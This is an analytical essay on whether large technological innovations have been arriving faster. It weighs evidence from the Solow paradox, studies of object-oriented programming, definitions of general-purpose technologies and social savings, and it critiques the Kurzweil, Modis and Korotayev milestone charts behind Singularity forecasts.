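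The shared history makes the innovations harder to count. One could count only personal computing, or count two innovations, as the tempo definition does. One could also count separately the graphical interface, the Ethernet network and the laser printer, all of which the Alto introduced. On that generous count, PARC produced about five large inventions in the early 1970s, perhaps one every five or six months. Judged only by the gaps between inventions, this was a small burst of the kind the tempo definition describes, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory noticed because the lags were so long.

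### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. Output per hour in the United States had grown by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only around half that since then, even though firms were buying more and more computers.

Part of the answer is that computers weren't everywhere yet. Assuming computer ownership rose steadily between the first two census surveys, only about one American household in eight had a computer in 1987. Firms had more, but computers were still a small part of their equipment and buildings.

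Economists estimate how much a type of equipment adds to output growth by multiplying its share of national income by the growth rate of its stock. If income from computers makes up 1 percent of national income and the stock of computers grows by 20 percent a year, computers add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. That contribution is easy to miss when growth varies by more than a percentage point from year to year.

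Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Output per hour grew nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve estimated in 2000 that growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and that information technology accounted for about two thirds of that rise. Their estimate of its contribution included both the use of computers throughout the economy and the increasingly efficient production of computers and chips.

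The economist Robert Gordon was more sceptical, arguing in the same year that part of the revival was a temporary effect of the economic boom and that the lasting part was confined to the manufacture of durable goods, including computers. If so, computer makers had become much more productive, but most of their customers had not. Productivity then kept growing quickly for several years after technology spending collapsed in 2000, which didn't fit either account neatly. Its growth slowed again after about 2004, although computers were still spreading.

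The two-thirds estimate is therefore uncertain, and it includes large machines, software and communications equipment as well as personal computers. Nobody has cleanly separated out the personal computer's share. The estimate is still good evidence that the effect was large. The effect also came late, since the revival began about 22 years after the Alto. An extra two thirds of a percentage point a year adds up over a decade, but nobody could have noticed it from one month to the next.

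### Brooks's argument against a silver bullet

The best-known argument about the benefits of programming methods comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM. Brooks (1986) predicted in *No Silver Bullet* that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. The essential difficulty is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. The accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward language or a long wait for a shared machine. If a fraction *a* of all the work is accidental, a perfect tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by

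1/(1 − *a*)

If half the work is accidental, any such tool can at most double productivity. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks thought that programmers had already removed too many accidental difficulties for that to be true. Most observers credited high-level languages, which let people write something closer to algebra than to machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain. By the formula, at least four fifths of the work must have been accidental before those languages existed, and the languages had already achieved most of the possible gain.

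Brooks was more hopeful about object-oriented programming than about most technical fads of the day. He thought it helped designers express a design without a lot of unnecessary text. But the design itself would be just as complex, so the method could bring a tenfold gain only if that unnecessary text made up nine tenths of the work, which he doubted.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a division that nobody had measured and assumes that a better method leaves the essential work untouched. If programmers can build a program from large classes that others have already designed and tested, they avoid some of the design work too. Brad Cox, who created the object-oriented language Objective-C, made a similar argument in *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*. He expected a software industrial revolution, though he described it as a change of culture rather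 than of technology.

Brooks (1995) moved some way towards this view in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*. He admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the hiding of a module's inner workings, and now considered it the only way to raise the level of software design. He expected most of the gain from object-oriented programming to come from this hiding and from libraries of ready-made parts. Programmers could use both without the rest of the method, so it is hard to say how much of any gain is due to object-oriented programming.

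Brooks judged that the decade ended without a tenfold gain. At the 2007 panel he doubted that any single technique had achieved one since, but guessed that if any had, it was object-oriented programming. Several panellists agreed that software productivity is very hard to measure. David Parnas, a pioneer of information hiding, compared a programmer who solves a problem in two days with 2,000 lines of code to one who takes three days and writes 500. The first looks six times as productive in lines per day, but the shorter program may be much easier to maintain.

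### What the studies of object-oriented programming found

Student experiments gave object-oriented programming some support. *Productivity Analysis of Object-Oriented Software Developed in a Commercial Environment* (Potok, Vouk and Rindos, 1999) summarises an experiment in which undergraduates were about 50 percent more productive with object-oriented programming when they could reuse existing code. Without reuse, the experimenters found no significant difference. In another experiment, graduate students who reused code were two to three times as productive, but all the participants used object-oriented design, so the experiment measured the effect of reuse rather than of the method.

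Potok and colleagues studied 19 commercial products from an IBM laboratory in North Carolina to see whether professionals gained anything from object-oriented programming. Eleven of the products were object-oriented and eight were procedural. The main analysis covered 15 of them, leaving out four object-oriented products that took much less effort because they were versions of existing software for another operating system.

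For each product, they compared the effort in person-months (*PM*) with the number of new or changed lines of code in thousands (*KLOC*). They fitted the equation

ln(*PM*) = *α* + *β*₁ ln(*KLOC*) + *β*₂*M* + *β*₃*M* ln(*KLOC*)

where *M* records which method the team used. If the method makes no difference, *β*₂ and *β*₃ are both zero. Adding the method to the equation improved the fit only slightly. The test statistic was 1.23, and it would have had to exceed 3.98 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

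This is decent evidence against a tenfold gain, which would have been obvious even with 15 products, but weak evidence against a modest one. Judging roughly from the scatter in the data, the study could easily have missed a difference in effort of up to about 50 percent, as large as the gain in the undergraduate experiment. The object-oriented products were also only first or second versions, too early for the benefits Coggins expected, and no team reported reusing code.

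Lines of code are a doubtful measure here too. If object-oriented programmers need fewer lines to do the same job, comparing effort per line will hide their advantage. Potok and colleagues answered that the number of lines predicted effort well for both methods. Their result shows that longer programs took more work, but not that a line accomplished as much with one method as with the other.

When Potok and colleagues ignored the method, the best-fitting formula was *PM* = 70.1 × *KLOC*^0.43, so a product ten times as large took only about 2.7 times the effort. This was their most surprising finding, because larger software projects usually take more effort per line. They suspected that deadlines were responsible. Large new versions had small teams and tight schedules, while small updates had established teams and plenty of time. In such a laboratory, the work a method saves may not show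 up in the figures, because the team has the same people and delivery date either way.

Hatton studied two similar tools after their release. The same skilled staff at one company had written both, one in C with a traditional design and the other in C++ with an object-oriented design. The tools had fairly similar defect rates, 2.4 per thousand lines in C and 2.9 in C++. But the staff spent 1,341 hours correcting 94 defects in the C++ tool, compared with 375 hours for 74 defects in the C tool. The average defect took about 14 hours to correct in C++ and about 5 hours in C.

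Eight very difficult defects had a big effect on that average, taking up 766 of the C++ hours, more than half the total. Hatton put the difference at 37 percent after excluding defects that took over 40 hours, although the hours and defect counts he printed imply about 57 percent. Simple corrections also took longer in C++. About 60 percent of the C corrections took less than two hours, compared with only 30 percent of the C++ ones.

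Hatton acknowledged that the comparison could not separate the effect of object-oriented design from that of C++ itself. The C++ tool also analysed programs in C++, which is harder to analyse than C. He found a similar pattern in Watts Humphrey's data on more than 70 programs in Pascal and C++, which makes it less likely that the result came only from this pair of tools. Both comparisons used C++, though, so they don't show how Smalltalk or Java would have done.

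Together, these studies suggest that object-oriented programming helped when programmers reused code, made little difference in their first few projects, and may have made some errors harder to find. They don't show its effect over the following decades, when libraries of ready-made classes became much larger.

### Two examples with no common size

The spread of object-oriented programming is much harder to observe than that of the personal computer. The personal computer is a product, so a census can count how many homes have one, and an economist can multiply the number of machines by their price. Object-oriented programming is a method, so its spread depends on what programmers actually do. *Adoption of Software Engineering Process Innovations* classifies technologies like it as process innovations for the firms that use them. A firm can buy a C++ compiler in a day, but it then has to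 change how its programmers work.

The economic effects probably also differ greatly in size. If programmers' work accounts for 1 percent of national income and object-oriented programming made all programmers 50 percent more productive, as in the undergraduate experiment, the one-time gain would be about half a percent of national income. Oliner and Sichel estimate that information technology added about two thirds of a percentage point a year in the late 1990s, or roughly 2.7 percent in four years, which is more than five times as much. The ratio would be far higher if the true gain from object-oriented programming was closer to zero, which is consistent with the IBM data.

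This comparison is rough, partly because the two effects overlap. Information technology includes software, some of which was written with object-oriented methods. These methods may have helped programmers write graphical programs that made personal computers worth buying. If so, the figures for computers include part of the benefit of object-oriented programming, but nobody has measured how much.

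The tempo definition counts the personal computer and object-oriented programming as one innovation each, but the total would depend heavily on which of them set the standard for what counts. Brooks discussed several new programming methods in his 1986 paper, and programmers could reasonably consider some of them as important as object-oriented programming. Ten such methods in a year might keep programmers busy without most other people noticing. Ten products as important as the personal computer in the same year would be a very different event, even if each took 25 years to reach half of all homes.

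## What counts as an innovation of that size

The personal computer and object-oriented programming differ too much in size to set a single standard, so the standard has to come from elsewhere. Economists and historians have proposed standards based on how new an idea is, how widely people use it, or how much they would lose without it. An innovation often meets one of these standards but not another.

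### How new the idea is

The economic historian Joel Mokyr sorted inventions by novelty in a 1990 book. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) quotes his definitions. A microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique. A macroinvention is a radically new idea that has no clear forerunner and appears "more or less ab nihilo" (from nothing). Mokyr thought that macroinventions depend largely on luck, so prices and profits have little influence on when they appear.

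Almost nothing passes this test if it is applied strictly. Mokyr himself calls the printing press a macroinvention, but its makers relied on existing ideas. Mokyr (2006), reviewing a book by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, named the minting of coins as one of its precursors. He welcomed the book's distinction between "technology-radical" inventions, such as X-rays, which rest on entirely new principles, and "use-radical" ones, such as the printing press, which combine familiar parts to produce something in a very different way.

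Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, made the idea measurable by ranking 13,070 English patents granted between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by how often the technical and legal literature of the time mentioned it, how many of ten modern reference books list it, and how many of nine biographical sources cover its inventor. They count the patents at the top of the ranking as macroinventions. Other researchers can check such a list, but it reflects what writers have found important and leaves out unpatented inventions.

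Novelty is also a property of inventions rather than innovations. A macroinvention could sit in a laboratory for decades before anyone used it.

### How widely people use it

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a class of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving and so becomes cheaper for its users, and it makes further inventions easier. Methods can also qualify. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and chemical engineering among its examples.

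The three marks come without a threshold, which lets in some unlikely candidates. Screws go into almost every machine, and people in every trade use felt-tip pens. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give a stricter list of six characteristics. A general-purpose technology

- develops together with the technologies that support it, as computers help engineers design the chips for later computers;
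- enables many other inventions that would have been impossible or too expensive without it;
- contributes to technologies that transform the economy and often society and politics;
- has no close substitutes;
- has many uses, or one use that matters across most of the economy;
- starts out crude and becomes more complex.

Screws and felt-tip pens don't count as general-purpose technologies because other things could do each of their jobs nearly as well. Lasers count, even though they fitted so easily into existing shops, hospitals and observatories that they caused little economic disruption. Bekar and colleagues left productivity out of their criteria because if economists counted only technologies that had raised productivity, they could never find out whether general-purpose technologies do so.

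A count of general-purpose technologies would miss some large innovations. The historian Alexander Field pointed to the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably had large effects on productivity. Bekar and colleagues accept that such innovations exist but put them in another class.

Some boundaries are also debatable. In his 2006 review, Mokyr wondered why the three economists included ships and printing but not the screw, and whether factory production was a technique at all. He objected that a printing press makes only one kind of product, whereas electricity helps people make almost everything. Bekar and colleagues later offered one definition that requires many uses and a broader one that also admits a technology with a single use if most of the economy relies on it, and printing meets only the broader definition.

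They also argue that research can show that a technology has all six characteristics but can rarely prove that it lacks them, because historians might have missed something. That position is reasonable in an argument about electricity, but it is awkward for anyone counting large innovations, who has to be able to rule some technologies out.

### What people would lose without it

The economist Robert Fogel argued in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) that wide use doesn't prove importance. American railways carried five times as much freight as boats in 1889, but Fogel observed that if railways and canals were close substitutes, slightly lower railway prices would have been enough to cause this. He therefore estimated a "social saving", the difference between what it cost to ship certain goods in 1890 and what it would have cost to ship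 them between the same places without railways.

In *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), the general formula is

social saving = (*c*₀ − *c*₁) × *Q*₁

where *c*₀ is the cost of one unit with the old technology, *c*₁ is the cost with the new one, and *Q*₁ is the amount people use once they have the new one. If a million people each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Economists usually express it as a share of national income. Leunig's survey includes these estimates:

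| Innovation | Place and year | Social saving as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, freight only | United States, 1890 | At most 4.7 percent |
| Cinema | United States, 1938 | 2.3 percent |
| Turnpike roads | England, 1815 | At least 1.65 percent |
| Ford's production line | United States, 1916 | About 1 percent |
| Stationary steam engines | Britain, 1800 | About 0.2 percent |

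The steam engine comes last mainly because its figure is for 1800, when engines were few and much more expensive to run than they later became. The size of an innovation therefore depends on when one measures it. Ford's figure is remarkable because it comes from one firm changing how it made one model of car. Under Mokyr's definition, the production line would probably count as a set of microinventions, yet within a decade it was worth five times as much, relative to the economy, as the steam engine had been in 1800.

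These numbers are all imprecise. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railways at about the same time as Fogel, estimated their social saving in 1890 at roughly double Fogel's figure. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001), two of the bank's economists re-examined Fogel's work and found that railways may have contributed much more than he concluded. The measure also leaves out some indirect benefits, such as the economies of scale that the mail-order firm Sears achieved because railways let it sell across the country.

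On the other hand, the formula exaggerates the benefit most for innovations that cut prices sharply, which are the ones the tempo definition is about. It values everything people now use at the old cost, although they would have bought much less at that price. Leunig compares the social saving with consumer surplus, the standard measure of how much buyers gain. If people keep spending the same total amount, consumer surplus is 95 percent of the social saving when the price falls by 10 percent, but 26 percent when it falls to a tenth. The exaggeration mattered little to Fogel, who wanted an upper limit on the importance of railways, but it distorts any ranking of innovations by size.

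### Five cases

The table applies these criteria to five innovations. Most of the verdicts are judgments based on the definitions, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

| Innovation | Macroinvention | Three marks | Six characteristics | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Yes, but use-radical | Mostly, though it has one kind of output | Yes, on the broader definition | Large for each book, hard to find in national figures |
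| Personal computer | Doubtful, as it made an existing machine small and cheap | Yes | Only as part of the computer | Perhaps 1 to 2 percent of output |
| Object-oriented programming | Borderline | In part, with little evidence of lower costs | Probably not, as close substitutes exist | Small, possibly near zero |
| Spreadsheet | Doubtful, as it imitated a paper ledger | In part | Probably not, as it is one use of the computer | Small or huge, depending on how one values extra calculations |
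| Large language models | Doubtful, as researchers built them up in steps | Probably | Probably, or as part of the computer | Depends on whether the alternative is another model or a person |

Printing shows how large an innovation can be without appearing in national statistics. Dittmar reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that economists have found no macroeconomic evidence of its effect. Yet between 1500 and 1600, European cities that had acquired presses in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar cities. Dittmar compares this puzzle to the Solow paradox about computers. Both findings can be true because most Europeans lived outside cities, and some of the extra growth may have come from people who would otherwise have moved to another city.

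Greenwood and Kopecky (2007, *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*) estimated that the personal computer brought a gain worth 2 to 3 percent of consumer spending. If consumer spending is about two thirds of output, that is roughly 1.3 to 2 percent of output. This is less than half of Fogel's figure for railways, but Greenwood and Kopecky estimated consumer surplus, which avoids the exaggeration in Fogel's method.

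Object-oriented programming does badly on the stricter tests because programmers can do the same jobs in the procedural style, apparently at a similar cost in the few commercial projects that researchers compared. It may not be a technology as Bekar and colleagues define the term. They classify ideas such as mechanical advantage, which people apply when they design levers, separately as general-purpose principles, and encapsulation could plausibly be one of these.

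The electronic spreadsheet reached personal computers in 1979 with VisiCalc, a program for the Apple II. When the user changes one number in a grid of cells, the program recalculates every figure that depends on it. Suppose a manager used to work out a budget by hand twice a year, taking ten hours each time, and now recalculates it 200 times a year to test different assumptions. Fogel's formula gives a saving of nearly 2,000 hours, about a year's work. But the manager was willing to spend only 20 hours a year on the task before, and most of the other 198 calculations are probably worth much less than ten hours each. The true gain is between 20 and 2,000 hours, and the formula can't narrow that range.

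How much people would lose without large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends on whether each model counts as a separate innovation or all of them count as one. Most users could replace a single model with a rival and lose little, but if every model disappeared, the next best alternative would often be hours of a person's work, and the loss could be very large.

The criteria disagree because they measure different things. Ford's production line saved a lot of money with few new ideas, while lasers have many uses but haven't disrupted the economy. Social saving depends on both how much people use an innovation and how much better it is than the alternative, so it can be tiny for something everybody uses if the alternative is nearly as good. Anyone who reports a rate of large innovations has to say which of these properties makes an innovation large.

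### One innovation or several

Even with a single criterion, it isn't obvious where one innovation ends and another begins. The personal computer contains a microprocessor, an operating system, a screen interface and applications such as the spreadsheet. It could count as one innovation or four, and each of the four has parts of its own.

Electricity raises the same problem. Earlier writers often named the dynamo as the key invention, while Field preferred the steam turbine. Bekar and colleagues reply that commercial electricity also needed the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and transmission lines, and that no single one was critical. They would count all the knowledge about generating and distributing electricity as one technology.

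This is sensible history, but it makes innovations nearly impossible to date, and measuring the gap between two innovations requires a date for each. Bekar and colleagues think the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite moment of change. The number of innovations is equally uncertain. Some scholars recognize only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, whereas Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought every period had a handful.

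Splitting every innovation into four parts would quadruple the rate of innovation without changing its percentage growth. Splitting only the recent ones is worse because it makes a steady rate appear to accelerate. Suppose one large innovation arrived every 20 years throughout the twentieth century. If a historian splits the last one into four, the rate seems to jump to one every five years. This mistake is easy to make because people remember the parts of a recent technology much better than those of an old one.

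Measuring the value of each part doesn't solve the problem, because the values can't simply be summed. A personal computer is useless without a microprocessor and nearly useless without an operating system. Measured by what people would lose without it, each part seems to be worth almost as much as the whole computer, so adding the two values counts the same benefit twice.

Substitutes cause the opposite error. According to Leunig, Fogel's data implied that railways would have been worth more than a third of American national income in 1890 if wagons had been the only alternative. With rivers and canals available, Fogel put the saving on long-distance trade in farm products at about 1 percent. Losing either the railways or the canals alone would have cost little because the other remained. Estimating the two losses separately therefore misses that losing both would have been a disaster.

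### A moving baseline

The size of an innovation can be measured in absolute terms or relative to what already exists. Suppose an innovation adds 1 percent to output in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year. A century later the economy is about 19 times as large, and an innovation that adds the same absolute amount raises output by only 0.05 percent. Innovations that meet an absolute threshold therefore become easier to produce as the economy grows, while meeting a relative threshold takes an innovation 19 times as big as it did a century earlier.

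Rankings have a similar problem. If historians define macroinventions as the top 1 percent of patents, there are 131 among the 13,070 that Nuvolari and colleagues studied. Ten times as many patents would contain ten times as many macroinventions, even if the best patents were no better than before.

Computing probably has the fastest-moving baseline. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, considered what would happen if chips kept doubling in speed and memory capacity every two years, the pace he took from Moore's law. After 20 years they would be about a thousand times better. Computers might then do mostly the same things as before, only much faster and almost for free. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, as it already had in photography and music, and the sectors it took over would then improve as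 quickly as chips.

In the first case, computing would eventually contribute almost nothing to growth, because further improvements to something nearly free save hardly any money. In the second, growth could become extremely fast. Quiggin noted that communications productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, and that from around 1990 it grew by about 70 percent a year for the kinds of communication that could become digital.

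The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is *ε* and the price falls to a fraction *p* of its old level, the amount of computing that people buy is multiplied by *p*^(−*ε*) and their total spending by *p*^(1−*ε*). If the price falls a thousandfold and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 32 times as much computing but spend about 1/32 as much on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32,000 times as much and spend about 32 times as much. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because computing keeps a constant share of the economy only if the elasticity is exactly 1. In 2005, he judged that it was a bit above 1.

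Faster chips also don't speed up every job equally. A commenter on the post, whose company had sold image-processing software to the printing industry for 13 years, said its customers' work had doubled in speed only about once a decade. That is a fourfold gain over 20 years, which he attributed more to better software than to faster machines. This is one person's experience, but it shows why we can't treat a thousandfold improvement in a component as a thousandfold innovation.

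### Fixing the unit by its effect

The best way to handle both problems is to define the unit by its effect. One could, for example, count one large innovation whenever new technology raises total output by 1 percent. It then doesn't matter whether the personal computer is one innovation or four, as long as one measures the combined effect. The baseline doesn't matter either, because each unit is a percentage of current output.

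This also makes the tempo definition a testable claim about economic growth. One such innovation a month would raise output by about 13 percent a year, and one a week by about 68 percent. One a day would multiply output by 38 in a year.

This precise measure has serious drawbacks. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year through better technology already produces three units a year, and nobody calls that a Singularity. Most of those units would consist of many small improvements, so the count would no longer pick out events like the arrival of the personal computer. The count would also lag, because an innovation's effect on output becomes visible only after people adopt it. An observer using this measure in 1800 would have dismissed the steam engine, and nobody could confirm a burst of innovation while it was happening. The count might also miss some innovations entirely, such as lasers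 and printing.

A unit based on what people can do would capture more of this. Crossing an ocean in a day or talking to someone on another continent would count even if neither changed output much. But someone would have to list the abilities, and the slicing problem would return. Sending a photograph and sending a film might count as one new ability or two.

### Vinge's own comparison

No unit of this kind would fit the event Vinge had in mind. In his 2005 talk, he listed several possible comparisons for the Singularity. One was incomprehensibly complex and rapid progress, which is close to the tempo definition. Another was inventions like printing, agriculture and fire, all at least as important as the personal computer. He thought the rise of humankind was perhaps a closer comparison than either.

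On that view, no number of innovations the size of the computer would add up to the Singularity, however quickly they came. The rise of humankind took hundreds of thousands of years at least, so Vinge can hardly have chosen it as a comparison because it was brief. He did think it made later invention far faster, but that happened because a new kind of mind had started inventing.

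## Whether large innovations have been arriving faster

Most people who expect a burst of large innovations argue from history, although one could in principle come without warning. They list the most important past events and point out that the gaps between them have been shrinking. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, attributes this to positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution or technology produces more capable methods that help create the next stage.

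A steady rate of innovation could produce charts almost identical to the ones that seem to show large innovations arriving faster. Other kinds of evidence mostly show a rate that rises and falls in waves, holds steady or declines, though few of them measure innovations as large as the personal computer.

### How the milestone charts are built

Kurzweil's best-known charts plot each event by how many years ago it happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 1, which means that if one event happened a tenth as long ago as another, the gap after it is about a tenth as long.

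The data for these charts came from the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he collected 302 events from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He acknowledged the data's weaknesses. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

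Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, restricted the list to human history and combined 128 events into 14 milestones. The events came from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list Modis had made with a colleague, and 25 events supplied by ChatGPT, with a few suggestions from other scientists. These are the ten most recent milestones, with dates from Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*.

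| Milestone | Approximate date | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| First cities, agriculture | 8070 BC | 4,620 |
| Wheel, writing | 3450 BC | 2,914 |
| Classical thought, democracy | 536 BC | 1,121 |
| Zero, decimals | 585 | 928 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
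| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | Unknown |

Even on this list, the recent speed-up is much slower than the doubling every ten years that Kurzweil estimated in a talk to the Long Now Foundation (2005). The time between milestones fell from 103 years for the gap that began in 1800 to 28 years for the one that began in 1995. That is a little under two halvings in about 160 years, measured between the midpoints of the gaps, so the rate of innovation doubled about every 84 years.

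Modis's charts show "complexity" rather than gaps, but the two are the same measurement. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, which makes the added complexity

Δ*C* = *I*/Δ*T*

where *I* is the importance they share and Δ*T* is the gap. With *I* fixed, complexity is just one divided by the gap, or the rate of innovation. A rising complexity curve therefore adds no evidence beyond the dates.

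The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. One milestone on the list combines electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane. If each counted separately, the shortest gaps on the list would probably fall around 1900, and innovation would seem to have slowed since.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow researcher who models long-run history mathematically, re-analysed the older list in the *Journal of Big History*. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years, then looked for the curve that fitted best. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. Korotayev found that it was hyperbolic, the kind of growth that has a finite-time singularity:

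*r*(*t*) = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

Here *r* is the number of milestones per year and *t* is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. Its reciprocal is the gap between milestones, (2029 − *t*)/2.054 years, which is slightly less than half the time left until 2029. This almost exactly matches the sequence of halving gaps described earlier.

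Korotayev's formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates (on a logarithmic scale). A high score is easy to get here because the gaps on the list range from 6 billion years to 45 years. Even a formula that was typically wrong by a factor of two would account for about 98 percent. The gaps given by Korotayev's formula are typically within about a fifth of the listed ones, so the list is quite regular. It is unclear whether the regularity comes from history or from how people make lists.

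### How a steady rate can look like acceleration

Suppose one large innovation has arrived every year for the past 1,024 years, all equally important. A historian who remembers recent events better than old ones lists the innovations from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 years ago.

| Years before the present | Years to the next event in the full record | Years to the next event on the historian's list |
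|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 512 |
| 256 | 1 | 128 |
| 64 | 1 | 32 |
| 16 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

On Kurzweil's axes, the full record gives a flat line, but the historian's list gives a perfectly straight line with a slope of 1, even though the rate of innovation never changed. The rate calculated from the list is 2 divided by the number of years before the present. This is nearly the same as Korotayev's formula, with 2 in place of 2.054 and today's date in place of 2029.

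The axes make such a line more likely. If an event happened 100 years ago and the next one has already happened, the gap between them can't be more than 100 years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Points far below the diagonal represent events that came very close together relative to their age, such as two inventions ten years apart in the Bronze Age. Historians usually merge such events into one or can't date them precisely enough to separate them. The remaining points tend to lie in a band just below the diagonal.

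Modis's way of grouping events strengthens the effect. He sorted them into time intervals that became wider further back in time, and took the peaks as milestones. If each interval is twice as long as the one after it and contributes one milestone, the gaps between milestones will roughly halve each time, no matter what happened. The effect is less automatic in his data because he used clusters of events to choose the intervals, but the wide early intervals could still hide many separate innovations.

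Recent technology is also easier to divide into parts, which creates the false speed-up described earlier for the personal computer. For example, a reader who commented on an IEEE Spectrum article in 2009 wrote a list to show how much had changed since about 1957, and it included eight-track tapes, audio cassettes, the Sony Walkman, CDs and MP3 players. A list for 1900 would probably group all the ways of recording sound under "the phonograph".

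Modis raised the memory problem himself in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the internet was. He conceded that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern in his data. Modis later recalled that he got this passage into the book "despite the vehement objections of the editor".

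He later answered that the most important milestones should survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onwards. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of forgetting, since nobody is likely to forget the steam engine. It doesn't help with the problem of division, because someone still has to decide to count the car and the aeroplane as one milestone but the transistor and the internet as two.

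His list also changed in ways that should have mattered more. In the 2012 version, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. In the 2025 version, fire came first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* followed 300,000 years ago. Modis found that his curve kept nearly the same shape. He took this to show that his results were robust, but it also suggests that most of the dates hardly affect them.

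### Whether independent lists agree

The best reply to these objections is that people working from different sources have made similar charts. Korotayev compared Modis's list with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled his at about the same time without knowing of Modis's work. The two lists had no sources in common, since Modis used only works in English and most of Panov's sources were by Russian scientists. Panov listed 20 events and Modis listed 27, and only one event had roughly the same name and date on both lists.

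Korotayev nevertheless got almost the same formula from Panov's list, with a constant of about 1.9 and a singularity in 2027. He wrote that he had serious doubts about both lists, including many of the dates, until he saw how closely the results matched. The agreement makes it unlikely that either man invented a pattern.

The agreement is much weaker evidence that innovation sped up. Historians in Moscow and Geneva use different sources, but they live at the same time and know more about the nineteenth century than about the ninth, so they can agree because they share a bias. The constant of about 2 mostly reflects how finely each author divided the past. If Panov had split every event into two evenly spaced ones, his constant would have roughly doubled.

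The closeness of the two dates is also less impressive than it looks, because both depend almost entirely on the last few entries, where the two lists are most alike. Both lists have a milestone for the Renaissance or printing, one for industrialisation, one in 1950 and one in the 1990s. Older entries barely affect the date, since moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 would change the formula's gap for an event 10,000 years ago by only 1 percent.

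The date depends on the method too. Panov's calculation from his own list gave 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's result from the same events. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, used a different list and method and got 1981.

Korotayev thought the date marked a turning point in the rate of innovation, as von Foerster's date had for world population, and did not expect the rate to go to infinity. He believed the slowdown had already begun.

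### Forecasts that have come due

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended his "Law of Acceleration" to thought itself. Another version of his calculation gave 1921. His argument resembled Kurzweil's, but he made it before antibiotics, television and the computer existed.

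Political blogger Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, tested Kurzweil's chart by extending it to the previous month, by which time major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied, as he later did to Kelly, that nobody could validly extend such a chart, and added that it was meant only to show that a process had accelerated in the past. This is a fair defence of the chart, but it means the forecast needs other support.

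*The Economist* made fun of such forecasts in March 2006, after Gillette launched a five-bladed razor. Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades* describes the magazine's graph of blades per razor, which had five data points. According to Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006), the magazine forecast a 14-bladed razor in 2100 if the curve was a power law, but suggested that a hyperbola might fit the latest razors better.

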